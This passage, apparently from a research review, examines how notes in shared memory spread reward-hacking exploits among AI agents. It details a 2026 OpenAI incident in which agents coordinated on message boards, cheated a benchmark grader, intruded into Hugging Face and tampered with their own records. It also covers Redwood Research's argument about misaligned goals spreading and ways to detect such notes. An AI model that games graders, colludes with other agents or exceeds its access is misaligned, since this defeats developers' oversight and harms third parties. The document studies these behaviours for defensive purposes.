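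In each round of one set-up, a trained model and a second model solved the same new problem and saved their code and results in a shared memory, which the second model could consult in later rounds. Cheating spread most to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers instead gave models ten of the trained model's passing programs as examples, Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%.

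Hu and colleagues also derive when cheating spreads from one agent to the next. If cheats are still rare among the shared programs, their share changes at each step by a factor of

**R = k × θ₁ / u₀**

Each agent sees k examples. If exactly one is a cheat, the agent cheats with probability θ₁. If none is, it solves the task honestly with probability u₀. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 5%, R is 0.5 when u₀ is 50%, so cheating dies out. When u₀ is only 10%, R is 2.5 and cheating spreads, because agents produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

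The trained models earned rewards only for their own scores and finished training before they shared anything. The experiment therefore shows that agents can pass on exploits through a shared memory without being rewarded for it. It can't show whether such a reward would make agents write more about exploits or explain them more clearly to the next agent.

A direct test could combine this experiment with SAGE's comparison of reward rules. Two groups of agents would train on the same programming tasks with the same weak grader, one with w set to 0 and the other with w set to, say, 0.6. An untrained model would then attempt new tasks with notes from each group, and both the weak and the strict grader would mark its work. If the second group's notes raised the weak grader's marks by more than the first group's but did not change the strict grader's marks, cross-episode credit would be the likely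 cause. A third group, trained with w at 0.6 and the strict grader, would show whether the same credit produces skill notes when the grader is sound.

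## How training can favour such notes without crediting the writer

A developer could avoid cross-episode credit by setting w to zero, so that the writer of a note gains nothing when a later instance scores well. But developers also choose between versions of a model, prune memory stores and rewrite shared instructions, and each of these can favour notes that raise later scores.

### What makes an incentive hidden

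Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of problem in learners much simpler than language models. They call an existing incentive hidden if even unlimited training would not teach the learner to act on it. For example, their news recommender has an incentive to drive some readers away, but this incentive stays hidden if training uses only the accuracy of the current prediction, because nothing then links today's article to tomorrow's readers. A seemingly harmless change to the training algorithm can reveal the incentive, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

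A learner may also fail to pursue an incentive that its training does reveal, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another incentive is stronger. Good behaviour in a complicated system is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, so Krueger and colleagues built tiny test environments in which a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

### A game against one's own last move

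In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but its opponent is its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, much as writing a note takes a little effort now and raises a later score. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers wanted the learner to defect, since that would show that its training did not account for the effect on later rewards.

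A policy gradient that used only the current reward passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Although each learner still updated only on its current reward, many populations learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent copying. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent copying gives that learner more chances to spread.

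This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, on that step's reward alone. Krueger and colleagues reason that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward. A learner that defects among cooperators scores 0.5 the first time. If it keeps defecting, its previous defection lowers its score to −0.5, below the cooperators' 0, so the outer loop may replace it.

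Two control experiments separated this effect from the longer time horizon. In the first, the outer loop was a policy gradient on the total reward over a set number of steps, and learners cooperated only when that number was greater than one. The second used Q-learning with no outer loop, which estimated the average immediate reward of each action. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, because its own behaviour linked each choice to the one before. However, those runs began from a cooperative state with a made-up record of defection going badly. Without these starting conditions, Q-learning always defected.

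The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. A learner had to predict two random numbers, both averaging zero, and could make the first easier to predict in future by deliberately guessing too high on the second. Learners often picked up this trick under population-based training, but not under ordinary training.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted what each reader would click, and its top recommendation increased that type of reader's interest in the topic. Readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. In 20 trials, population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and the interests changed further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few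 hundred steps.

The researchers built the simulation so that readers would always change somewhat, so the question is whether the outer loop made them change more. When networks of equal accuracy were compared, it did so only at accuracies above 60%. Below that, networks with the outer loop changed their readers less than networks without it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive, which is plausible, but the evidence is less clear than in the game.

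### Swapping environments, and stores

Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then loses the 0.5 itself while the next learner in that copy receives the benefit, so cooperators no longer score better than their rivals. The population must be larger than the number of steps between comparisons, or learners return to their own copies too soon.

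In both small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level. The main exception was a population of ten compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. On the news site, swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in readers under population-based training, and it slowed learning when population-based training was not used. The copies had developed different audiences, so a network suited to one audience did badly with the next.

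The same thing can happen when a developer chooses between two versions of an agent, each with its own memory store. Suppose both score 40% without notes. Version B writes notes about a grader quirk. Reading them raises either version's score to 82% in the next round, but writing them lowers B's own score by two points. When each version reads its own notes, B scores 80% and A scores 40%, so the developer keeps B. No update has credited B for a note, but the developer has still selected weights that tend to produce such notes. If each version instead reads only what the other wrote in the previous round, A scores 82% and B scores 38%, so the developer keeps A.

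Swapping would penalise skill notes in the same way, so it suits comparisons between versions better than everyday use. It also has no effect if every agent runs the same weights, because the reader is then a copy of the writer.

### Four routes in language agents

| Route | Input | Selection step | Output | What the pressure changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning a store | Notes and the scores of tasks that used them | The system drops or ranks down notes with a low estimated value | A store with more high-scoring notes | Stored text |
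| Rewriting a playbook | A shared instruction file and a benchmark | The system keeps edits that do well on the benchmark | A new version of the file | Stored text |
| Notes for one's own use | Long episodes with a store that others can read | Training reinforces notes that helped the writer later in the episode | A model that takes more notes, which others can find | Weights |
| Reading a shared store | Episodes in which agents can open the store | Training reinforces reading that raised the reader's score | A model that reads more, so that each note reaches more readers | Weights, but directly only for reading |

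### Pruning by later score

In *AdMem* (2026), each reward updates the estimated value of the memories the agent retrieved for the task. The system then favours entries that have high values and closely match the new task, and deletes those it rarely retrieves. The writer of an entry receives no reward from later scores, but those scores raise or lower the entry's estimated value.

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a broader rating with eleven features, including how much an entry has helped on later tasks. When the store is full, the system removes the lowest-rated entries. One version of the rating favours memories that are successful, specific and frequently used. Stored answers are usually specific, and quirk notes are usually used often, so both could be rated highly.

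*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) trains a separate controller to choose memory operations and rewards it at the end of each task. The paper acknowledges that tidying the memory store may help later tasks "without receiving that future credit". The controller therefore lacks an incentive that *AdMem* provides by estimating the value of individual entries.

Like SAGE's bonus, these value estimates can reward an entry that made no difference. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) tests entries more carefully. A model records a website visit without seeing any later question, and a reader then answers a question twice, with and without the record. Records raised the reward by 0.33 more on questions whose answers they contained than on matched control questions. Pruning a store by this measure would therefore favour records that contain answers, even in a test where copying those answers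 defeats the purpose.

This kind of selection has a limited effect because it does not change the models' weights. Suppose agents write 100 notes in each round, one of them about a grader quirk, and the system keeps 90% of the quirk notes from round to round but only 60% of the others. The store eventually settles at about 10 quirk notes and 248 others, so the quirk notes' share rises from 1% to about 4% and stays there as long as agents write the same mix. It could rise further if agents imitated the notes they read when writing new ones. If the system ranks quirk notes first, they could make up much of what agents read even at 4% of the store.

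### Rewriting a playbook against a benchmark

Some systems keep one set of instructions, often called a playbook, and revise it after each attempt. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), a model compares the playbook with a reflection on the latest attempt and adds only the insights the playbook lacks. *RIZZ* (2026) describes this method as changing the model's input instead of its weights, and warns that unverified rules could contaminate a playbook shared by all tasks.

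*Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes such a playbook for agents that do research on an industrial recommender system. Lessons are extracted from the log after each session, and the next agent reads them at the start. The lessons include past errors, written as "DO NOT" instructions, and strategies that have consistently worked. Most of this looks like skill, but the playbook also records the exact validation command and its expected output. This can help an agent notice a mistake, but it could also show the agent what output to imitate.

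The pressure is stronger when a benchmark decides which edits are kept. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. One edit made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judging model favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each, and the figures come from single runs. Still, rerunning an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so the jump is too large to be noise.

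A loop like this can also delete skill notes. In another of Wahi's cases, a data error labelled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge marked this as wrong, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the instructions. The system kept any edit that did not lower the pass rate on its training cases, so edits that achieved nothing could accumulate.

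*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* argues that it helps to keep what the system learns in text. It uses GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a system prompt to earn more reward. If a hack earns reward, the optimiser has to write it into the prompt, where one would expect to find it in plain English. Wahi's preamble was readable too, but a reviewer could easily have taken it for house style. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that a small change of wording can have large effects that are hard to predict from reading it.

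Deleting the playbook normally removes the problem, because the weights have not changed. This is no longer true if the developer later trains a model on successful transcripts from agents that used the playbook.

### Notes to oneself that others find

When an episode is too long for the model's context, a note helps the writer itself. If the note raises the writer's own score on net, a policy gradient update changes the weights to make writing such notes more likely, even when w is zero. Other agents that can read the note also benefit, although their scores played no part in the update.

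Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that codebases and Slack workspaces can serve the same purpose as memory. In some of Wahi's early tests, the evaluation system had left result files in the agents' workspace, though nobody had written them as notes for later agents. Agents opened the files, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 cases of a contract test. In a clean workspace without tools, agents with the same instructions scored 68.1%.

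*Agentic Memory* (2026) rewards note-taking more directly. Part of its training reward is the share of saved entries that a language model judges high-quality, given the question and its expected answer. This favours saving whatever looks like an answer, and a model trained this way could keep doing so when it writes to a shared store.

Developers often run many attempts at one task in parallel, so an answer stored by one attempt can help all the others. Some training methods reward each attempt by how far it beats the group's average, which partly counteracts the problem. In a group of eight, a note that raises the other seven agents' pass rates by 40 percentage points raises the average by 35. The writer's relative score falls by the same amount, much as in context swapping. But if the note reaches only agents in other groups or later batches, the writer's relative score does not fall.

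### Learning to read the store

An agent that opens a shared store and finds an answer raises its own score, so training reinforces the reading even if no credit passes between episodes. Let a be the chance that a visit turns up a useful note, D the amount by which the note raises the score, and c the amount by which looking lowers it. Reading raises the expected score when a is greater than c/D. With the quirk note from the earlier example (D = 0.42) and c = 0.02, the threshold is about one useful visit in 21.

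Notes left by a few agents could gradually bring a store past that point. If training then raised the share of instances that open the store from 5% to 80%, each note would reach sixteen times as many readers. This training reinforces reading and need not change the probability of writing, but each note would now affect more scores. Reinforcing reading might also make agents write more, for instance if the habit of reading notes generalises to writing them or if the notes include requests for readers to add their own.

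No published experiment seems to isolate this effect. *Agentic Memory* comes closest by rewarding agents for retrieving memories relevant to the question, but it doesn't test whether the reward changes what agents write for others. The mechanism is one possible explanation for why note-sharing increased during an OpenAI training run.

### Misaligned goals in memory

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that memory could spread goals as well as tricks. In its example, an AI occasionally comes to dislike how its developer treats AI systems. It writes a note, in a memory format people can't read, that makes later instances care more about this. Over many rounds, an occasional concern could become a lasting goal strong enough to motivate taking power over the developer. Goals that involve long-term influence might spread especially well, since they give an AI a reason to pass them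 on.

Tests before release could miss this because the goal would be rare or absent then. A tester could build an equally large memory store but might not be able to reproduce the long series of changes that produced the real one. In a scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped to write, developers keep correcting agents whose growing memories have visibly changed their goals. Agents whose drift goes undetected survive, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common.

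Redwood Research proposes five targeted countermeasures:

- Ask the AI to look for signs of spread and to help build test memories containing harmful ideas. This may stop working if reading the memories makes it agree with them.
- Repeat alignment tests throughout deployment, at the cost of the testers' time.
- Limit what carries over, for example by using several separate stores or deleting memories periodically.
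- Monitor the agents with a copy of the model that can't read their memories. It may miss problems that only make sense with that context.
- Keep memories in readable text, although agents might still hide messages in it and other formats may work better.

According to the post, the first, second and fourth should remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. It also describes the risk as speculative, with no clear examples yet.

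Redwood Research's later post *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls this the most plausible near-term route to AI systems that consistently work against their developers, though still quite unlikely with current models. Of the company reports it reviews, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discusses the danger for a particular model. Anthropic's main reassurance is that Mythos is not good enough at long-term, stealthy planning. According to the post, this is true for now but will probably stop being true soon. The post cites as a precedent the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. That trait spread through public posts, so it is weak evidence about memory stores.

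### Does selection among memories differ from training?

Readers of the first post disagreed about how much memory adds to the risks of training. One critic argued that selection among text memories favours similar things to reinforcement learning but is gentler, so if training has not produced a power-seeking model, memory selection probably won't either. The critic expected it instead to spread faults that training already produces, such as careless work or reward hacking.

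The post's author replied that dangerous goals can arise even if selection doesn't favour them from the start. They might come from an unusually ambitious task, or from an AI reflecting on its values. Work also persists in deployment, so an agent can affect a project that its successors will continue, which makes it more natural to think about long-term influence. In training, almost nothing the agent does matters after the episode ends, apart from its effect on the weights.

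The critic argued that the time horizon of selection matters, not whether files persist. Judging memories by their effect six months later would allow very few rounds of selection, and memories with quicker benefits would have spread long before then. Another reader objected that many deployed copies may develop separately, which raises the chance that at least one becomes misaligned and influences the rest. The critic eventually accepted that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, but still doubted that text alone could easily turn today's models into schemers, though memories in other formats might be worse.

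The critic's argument about speed seems strong for text memories that a system regularly scores and prunes, and it makes score-only notes the more immediate concern. A note about a grader quirk can raise the score on the next task. A plan with a six-month horizon would take six months to produce its first result, and by then a store pruned daily would have gone through about 180 rounds of selection, each of which could favour the note.

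## Notes shared between agents in OpenAI's training and test runs in 2026

The best-documented case of agents leaving notes for each other began in May 2026, during training runs at OpenAI. Two months later, agents in a test built a much larger collection of notes, many of them about how to get past the grader. OpenAI described both in a technical report on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises that report and adds some details.

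### Requests on a package server

OpenAI runs many of its training tasks on isolated virtual computers, often without internet access. It gave agents access to an internal package server so they could still install software. The agents shared one login, so they could read what others had written there.

On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using several Google Drive links it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. While looking for a workaround, the agent happened to write a file to the package server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a message: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its reasoning shows it thought this was unlikely to work.

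On 13 May, other agents exploring the server found notes like this one and began to add their own. This turned the server into a shared store, which OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May, information from the board had helped agents reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around then, but the leaders who handled the server's outage in early July did not realise how significant it was.

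An agent can have good reason to post such a request even if only its own score counts in training. Suppose writing the message lowers the agent's expected score by 0.01, and the missing file would turn a certain failure into a certain pass. The request is then worth making if the chance of a useful reply is above 1%. A reply that supplies the file could even count as a skill note because, unlike a reply that gives only the answer, it lets the agent do the task as intended.

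### From one agent's memory to shared answers

OpenAI later used automated monitors to search agents' written reasoning for similar cases in training. It found rare cases in which agents without a collaboration tool had improvised their own channels. Often, one agent left a note in an outside system, either as external memory or to test the system. Another agent then found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and realised that they could use the system to communicate.

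OpenAI illustrates this with a hypothetical message, which it calls highly representative, written into a web address on a shared index page: "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?" The message contains a stored answer and a request for another. A reply could raise the writer's own score, but the stored answer helps only other agents, unless it encourages them to reply. Including an answer takes little extra effort, so an agent that expects favours in return has a reason to do it.

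If the first notes served as an agent's own external memory, agents could have started writing them without being rewarded for helping others, as with the notes to oneself in the previous section. Something like this happened in the July test, where restarts of the virtual computers sometimes erased an agent's recent work. Some agents seem to have backed up their notes on the message board, and one found messages there that it had written but did not remember sending.

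However, in the two cases that OpenAI describes in most detail, the package server in May and the main board in July, the first message was a request for help. OpenAI does not say how many exchanges began as one agent's memory.

### More serious sharing during training

OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication throughout one training run that contributed to the main model in the July test. The overall rate stayed roughly constant. The more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply but was still the rarer kind at the end.

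Training may have reinforced this behaviour, but the agents were also becoming more capable and the board was filling up with material to share, and either could also explain a rise within one run. The constant overall rate is some evidence against the simplest version of the previous section's reading mechanism, in which training leads more and more agents to read the store, but only if OpenAI's monitors counted reading as communication.

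OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. In some training tasks, an agent can delegate parts of its work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. A model could learn from this to send other agents any information that might help them, and then keep doing so when the agents have separate tasks and scores. This would explain why agents shared answers as well as requesting them. Testing this explanation would require a comparison with a similar model that had no multi-agent training, which OpenAI doesn't report.

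### The July test

ExploitGym is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, the agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI erased the old notes when it rebuilt the package server, and it resumed these tests on 7 July. It started tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same server and that it could create folders there, so it created one and used the folder's name to ask them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

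Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined a copy of this board and about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared information or ideas in roughly 37,000 messages, asked questions or made requests in 19,000, and reported results in 7,000.

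The agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the incident. These were 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) but 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

An agent with an impossible task loses little by spending its time on the board, because honest work would not earn it a pass. Under the formula that Hu and colleagues derived for the spread of cheating, cheats also take over more easily when honest solutions are rare. The conditions in the July test were therefore close to the worst case.

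ExploitGym's developers estimate that agents cannot exploit 30–40% of the target programs in the intended way, which is more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. If both figures are right, models had probably obtained some correct flags by other means, and OpenAI's grader had accepted them.

In the first hours, many agents on the board worked together on genuine solutions, although they were supposed to work separately. By 10 July, most messages were about tricking the scorer. About 700 agents later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. A language model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the intrusion during its busiest period. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as seeking to help other agents or the group.

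### Notes about a check that did not exist

Within an hour of the first message, an agent posted that the flags probably came from a formula agents could work out from public information. Another agent later confirmed this on its own task. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours.

But the agents also wrote that the flag alone would not be enough. They had read in the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, and in their instructions that other approaches would fail. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag by cheating, because they expected the scorer to find this in its transcript and disqualify it. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

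This central belief was wrong. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting it. Instead, they spent days trying to make their cheats look legitimate, which OpenAI says brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

That statement is clearest about the extra work. It does not settle whether agents that submitted the flag anyway passed, and at least one agent seems to have planned to submit it. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions. Many agents never had the chance to submit, because a large group of runs ended at the same time on 12 July, probably for some outside reason.

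The agents could not easily correct their mistake, because a run ends when the agent submits its work, and the agent does not find out whether the work passed. Mistakes they could check did not last as long. For example, one agent thought it had found a pattern in the restarts and told others to prepare for the next wave. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly rejected it.

The false belief also spread through notes that were otherwise useful. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder asked for the founder's full notes. The founder sent a file of findings that saved the successor from repeating some source code inspection, but the file also included the false claim that the scorer was strict about how an agent got its flag. The successor had a much larger budget and became an important coordinator. While it was active, it gave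 out about 10% of all assignments on the board, most of them aimed at making cheats look legitimate.

A score-only note has to raise a score, whatever its writer hoped. The note about the flags would have qualified if agents had used it freely, but the warnings beside it discouraged them from doing so. With a single trusted message that the flag was enough, hundreds of agents could have passed.

### Agents that risked their own result

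Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the board often relied on volunteers who risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the others. Some volunteers arranged for information about the scoring process to reach the board after they had submitted their work. A mistake could ruin the submission, and the volunteer could not use what the others learned because it would no longer be running. Other volunteers tried to shut down the program they were supposed to attack so that an easier version might replace it. If none did, they could not get the original back.

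One agent agreed to try to trigger a restart and promised to report the result. It never reported back, and its transcript ends just after the experiment. Within minutes, other agents wrote warnings not to repeat the attempt.

The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers that had little of their budget left. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that it had nothing to lose because it was poisoned, and that its experiment could save hundreds of others. The agent decided to keep its promise, but Wijk and colleagues are not sure that it carried out the experiment.

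If an agent cares only about its own score, it has no reason to volunteer unless the result could still help it. The earlier return formula shows how much concern for others would be enough. Let c be the chance of passing that the agent gives up, and B the expected number of extra passes for other agents. The experiment is worthwhile if

**w × B > c**

Here w measures how much the agent acts as if other agents' scores counted. It doesn't describe a training rule, because a test like this one doesn't update the model's weights.

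Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing and will lose that chance if it volunteers. If the experiment has a 10% chance of allowing 100 other agents to pass, B is 10, and any w above 0.002 is enough for the agent to volunteer. An agent with a 30% chance of passing would need a w above 0.03. So even a very weak tendency to help others could lead an agent to make what looks like a great sacrifice.

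Some agents reasoned in roughly this way. One was poisoned but still had a very large budget, and it decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent had first proposed sending information from the scoring process to the board. Minutes before submitting, it cancelled its experiment after estimating that the riskiest part had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its submission.

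The poisoned agents' false belief about the scorer made them think they had almost no chance of passing, but they could have passed by submitting the flag they already had. Some may therefore have given up an almost certain pass to learn about a check that did not exist.

Much of the ordinary sharing on the board could still have been self-interested, because an agent that helped to find a general cheat could use it too until its own run ended. But self-interested agents would probably also take other agents' findings while working only on their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, and explicit trades were rare. The clearest evidence of agents helping others without benefiting themselves comes from those that passed on their work as their runs were ending, or volunteered for experiments whose results they would never see.

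This could reflect concern for other agents, which the volunteers often expressed in their reasoning, but it could also reflect obedience. One volunteer wrote that it should "obey collective". A model that has learned to accept subtasks from other agents might carry out a risky assignment without comparing anyone's scores.

The published messages and reasoning show that some agents knowingly risked their own results, but Wijk and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened. Most transcripts were too long to read in full, often running to many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to find and summarise events. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have made the agents seem more coordinated than they were.

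### What the earlier training rewarded

The July test did not update any weights, so any learned tendency must have come from earlier training. OpenAI says that training reinforced the agents' improvised collaboration, but it does not say which parts of the collaboration were rewarded. The table compares what the agents did with what training would favour if it rewarded each agent only for its own score.

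| Behaviour | Effect on the agent's own score | Favoured by a reward for its own score? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving notes for itself | Can rise later in the same episode | Yes |
| Asking for a file or an answer | Rises if a useful reply comes in time | Yes |
| Reading other agents' notes | Rises if the notes help | Yes |
| Posting an answer for others | No change, unless it brings something in return | Usually not |
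| Risking its own run to inform others | Usually no change or a fall | No |

The first three can benefit the agent itself, so they could explain much of the reinforcement without any cross-episode credit.

Posting answers is harder to explain in this way. Agents that have found an answer are more likely both to score well and to have something to post, but this coincidence alone averages out over many episodes. Generalisation from multi-agent training could explain the behaviour. If training rewarded teams for joint results, agents would have learned to share information where sharing was rewarded, and could have kept the habit where it was not.

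OpenAI gives clearer examples of agents being rewarded for related behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original program. It managed to reach the hidden original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. Unauthorised probing of the computer systems around the task also became more common during one training run. Such probing could have helped agents discover that they could leave notes on the package server, but it doesn't explain why they wrote anything useful to others.

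The rebuilt server allows a partial test of whether the habit came from the models' weights or from old notes. The old messages were gone, but agents started at least two boards on 8 July, and the founder of the larger one did not know about the other. So they did not need old notes to copy. A search linked 1,196 transcripts from the July test to the main board, and 1,074 of them came from the internal research model. OpenAI had trained that model for persistence and collaboration, partly while the first message board was in use. This fits the idea that training taught the habit, but a capable model might also invent a message board without such training. Agents that OpenAI ran in the same period also shared answers on a public wiki, so the idea was not limited to this server.

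Specific practices could spread through the notes alone. On 10 July, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, because the main list had become too long. Other agents copied the idea without any change to their weights, and by 13 July about 19,500 messages used such mailboxes.

The evidence about training comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at the days around the July test. Some OpenAI researchers did tell the investigators that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate its training's role, so its statement that training reinforced the behaviour deserves some weight. But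 without the data, nobody outside the company can check how strong the effect was or which reward caused it.

Comparing versions of the model from the start and end of the training run could answer part of the question. Each version would attempt the same impossible tasks, starting with an empty server. If the later version posted more answers for other agents from the beginning, its weights must have changed in a way that favours sharing. If the two versions behaved alike until the server filled up, the accumulated notes would be a better explanation. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use after the incident.

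## Detecting such notes and removing the reward for them

A developer can check whether a note is score-only by running new tasks with and without it, then marking each output with both the original grader and a new one that no agent has had a chance to study. This gives four pass rates from only two runs per task, because both graders mark the same outputs.

### What each kind of note should produce

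In the earlier example, the later agent completed 40% of its tasks without a note. With the skill note, both graders should pass 60% of the tasks. With the quirk note, the original grader should pass 82% and the fresh grader should pass 40%. Stored answers and workarounds make no difference on new tasks, so the developer has to rerun some old tasks to tell these notes from useless ones.

| Note | New tasks, original grader | New tasks, fresh grader | Old tasks, original grader | Old tasks, fresh grader |
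|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill note | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Stored answer | Same | Same | Up | Up |
| Grader quirk | Up | Same | Up | Same |
| Test-specific workaround | Same | Same | Up | Same |
| Lowered standard | Up if the agent influences the scoring, otherwise same or down | Same or down | Up if the agent influences the scoring, otherwise same or down | Same or down |

On an old task, a correct stored answer passes the fresh grader because it is still right, but a workaround such as "return 1 January 2024" fails when the grader tries another date.

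The runs without the note are essential because two graders often disagree anyway. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak training grader with a stricter reference panel on medical questions. According to the panel, the training grader's rate of wrongly giving credit was about 39% near the start of training and rose by about 25 percentage points. Anyone who compared the graders only at the end would have blamed training for all of the disagreement, although most of it was there from the beginning.

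Other benchmarks can serve as a rough substitute for a fresh grader. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run at Poolside, a company that makes coding models. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agents had been finding the existing fixes in the projects' version history. They did this without notes, but a note about the history would produce the same pattern.

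### Where the test fails

If both graders have the same quirk, a quirk note raises both pass rates and looks like a skill note. A second language model may not be different enough to prevent this, since judges from every model family in *OSReward* tended to accept unfinished work. Careful human reviewers are more independent, but they are slow and expensive.

Planting an exploit avoids the need for a second judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts a layer of software between the agent and its environment to record every use of a planted exploit, much as Roth and colleagues did with the answer file in Wordle. A developer could let agents write notes in such an environment and count how often later agents used the exploit. The count would be exact but would miss any quirk that nobody had planted.

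Testing one entry at a time can also mislead. If two entries describe the same quirk, removing either one changes nothing, so a developer should also test the whole file.

A useful note can also look worthless if the developer tests it on the wrong kind of new task. In experiments reported in *Memory Tax* (2026), agents built up a memory on training tasks and then used it unchanged on test tasks. On web tasks, lessons distilled from earlier work could help more than pasting in the most similar past attempts, but on tasks that required using software tools, several of the distilling methods did worse than pasting.

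A bad note can also look useful. The notes about repairing outdated tests would have passed the four-way test on any sample of outdated tests, and only the cases with broken safeguards exposed the harm.

Passing only under the original grader doesn't prove that an agent was trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from unearned passes caused by a grader that is too weak. Repairing the grader may be enough if the agent worked in good faith, but an agent that was looking for exploits may find another.

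### Why reading the notes is not enough

Liang and colleagues conclude from their note audit that developers should check how agents behave with a note, not only read its text. In the audit, notes that a judge had rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions nearly as often as the broadest ones. Reading a note still takes much less effort than running dozens of tasks with it.

The wording of a note did give some indication of whether it was harmful, though. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.6's memory file already contained about 2,300 characters on the user's unrelated interests, such as gardening. Fewer of the model's new notes then stated a standing rule, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. Notes that did state a standing rule were about as harmful as before. A search for standing rules would therefore have caught many of this model's dangerous notes, but it would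 have worked less well on GPT-5.6, whose narrower notes still did harm.

Notes about grader quirks are probably harder to recognise. A note such as "Add a section headed 'Verification'" sounds like good practice, and a reader would have to know how the grader works to see the problem.

A reviewer learns more from the work itself. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models small programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass. The models cheated 55 times, always by adding a special case to the code. A language model that read the full record caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. The agents disclosed the special case every time they were asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus did not mention it without being asked in any of their 52 cheats.

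Before an agent saves a note, asking it how its work passed would be an easy precaution, but this might stop working if training penalised honest answers. Cheats are also harder to spot in larger projects. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on small problems but only 42–65% on problems from real software projects.

A reviewer also needs a record that the agent can't change. Ghosh kept a signed log of every command where the agent couldn't reach it. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting the agent's own transcript hid two commands from a simple keyword check, but the log still contained them. Sonnet 5.5 never edited its transcript in 40 runs, so the log was a precaution in these tests. For a memory store, a similar log could record which episode wrote each note and which later ones read it.

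### Clearing or isolating the store

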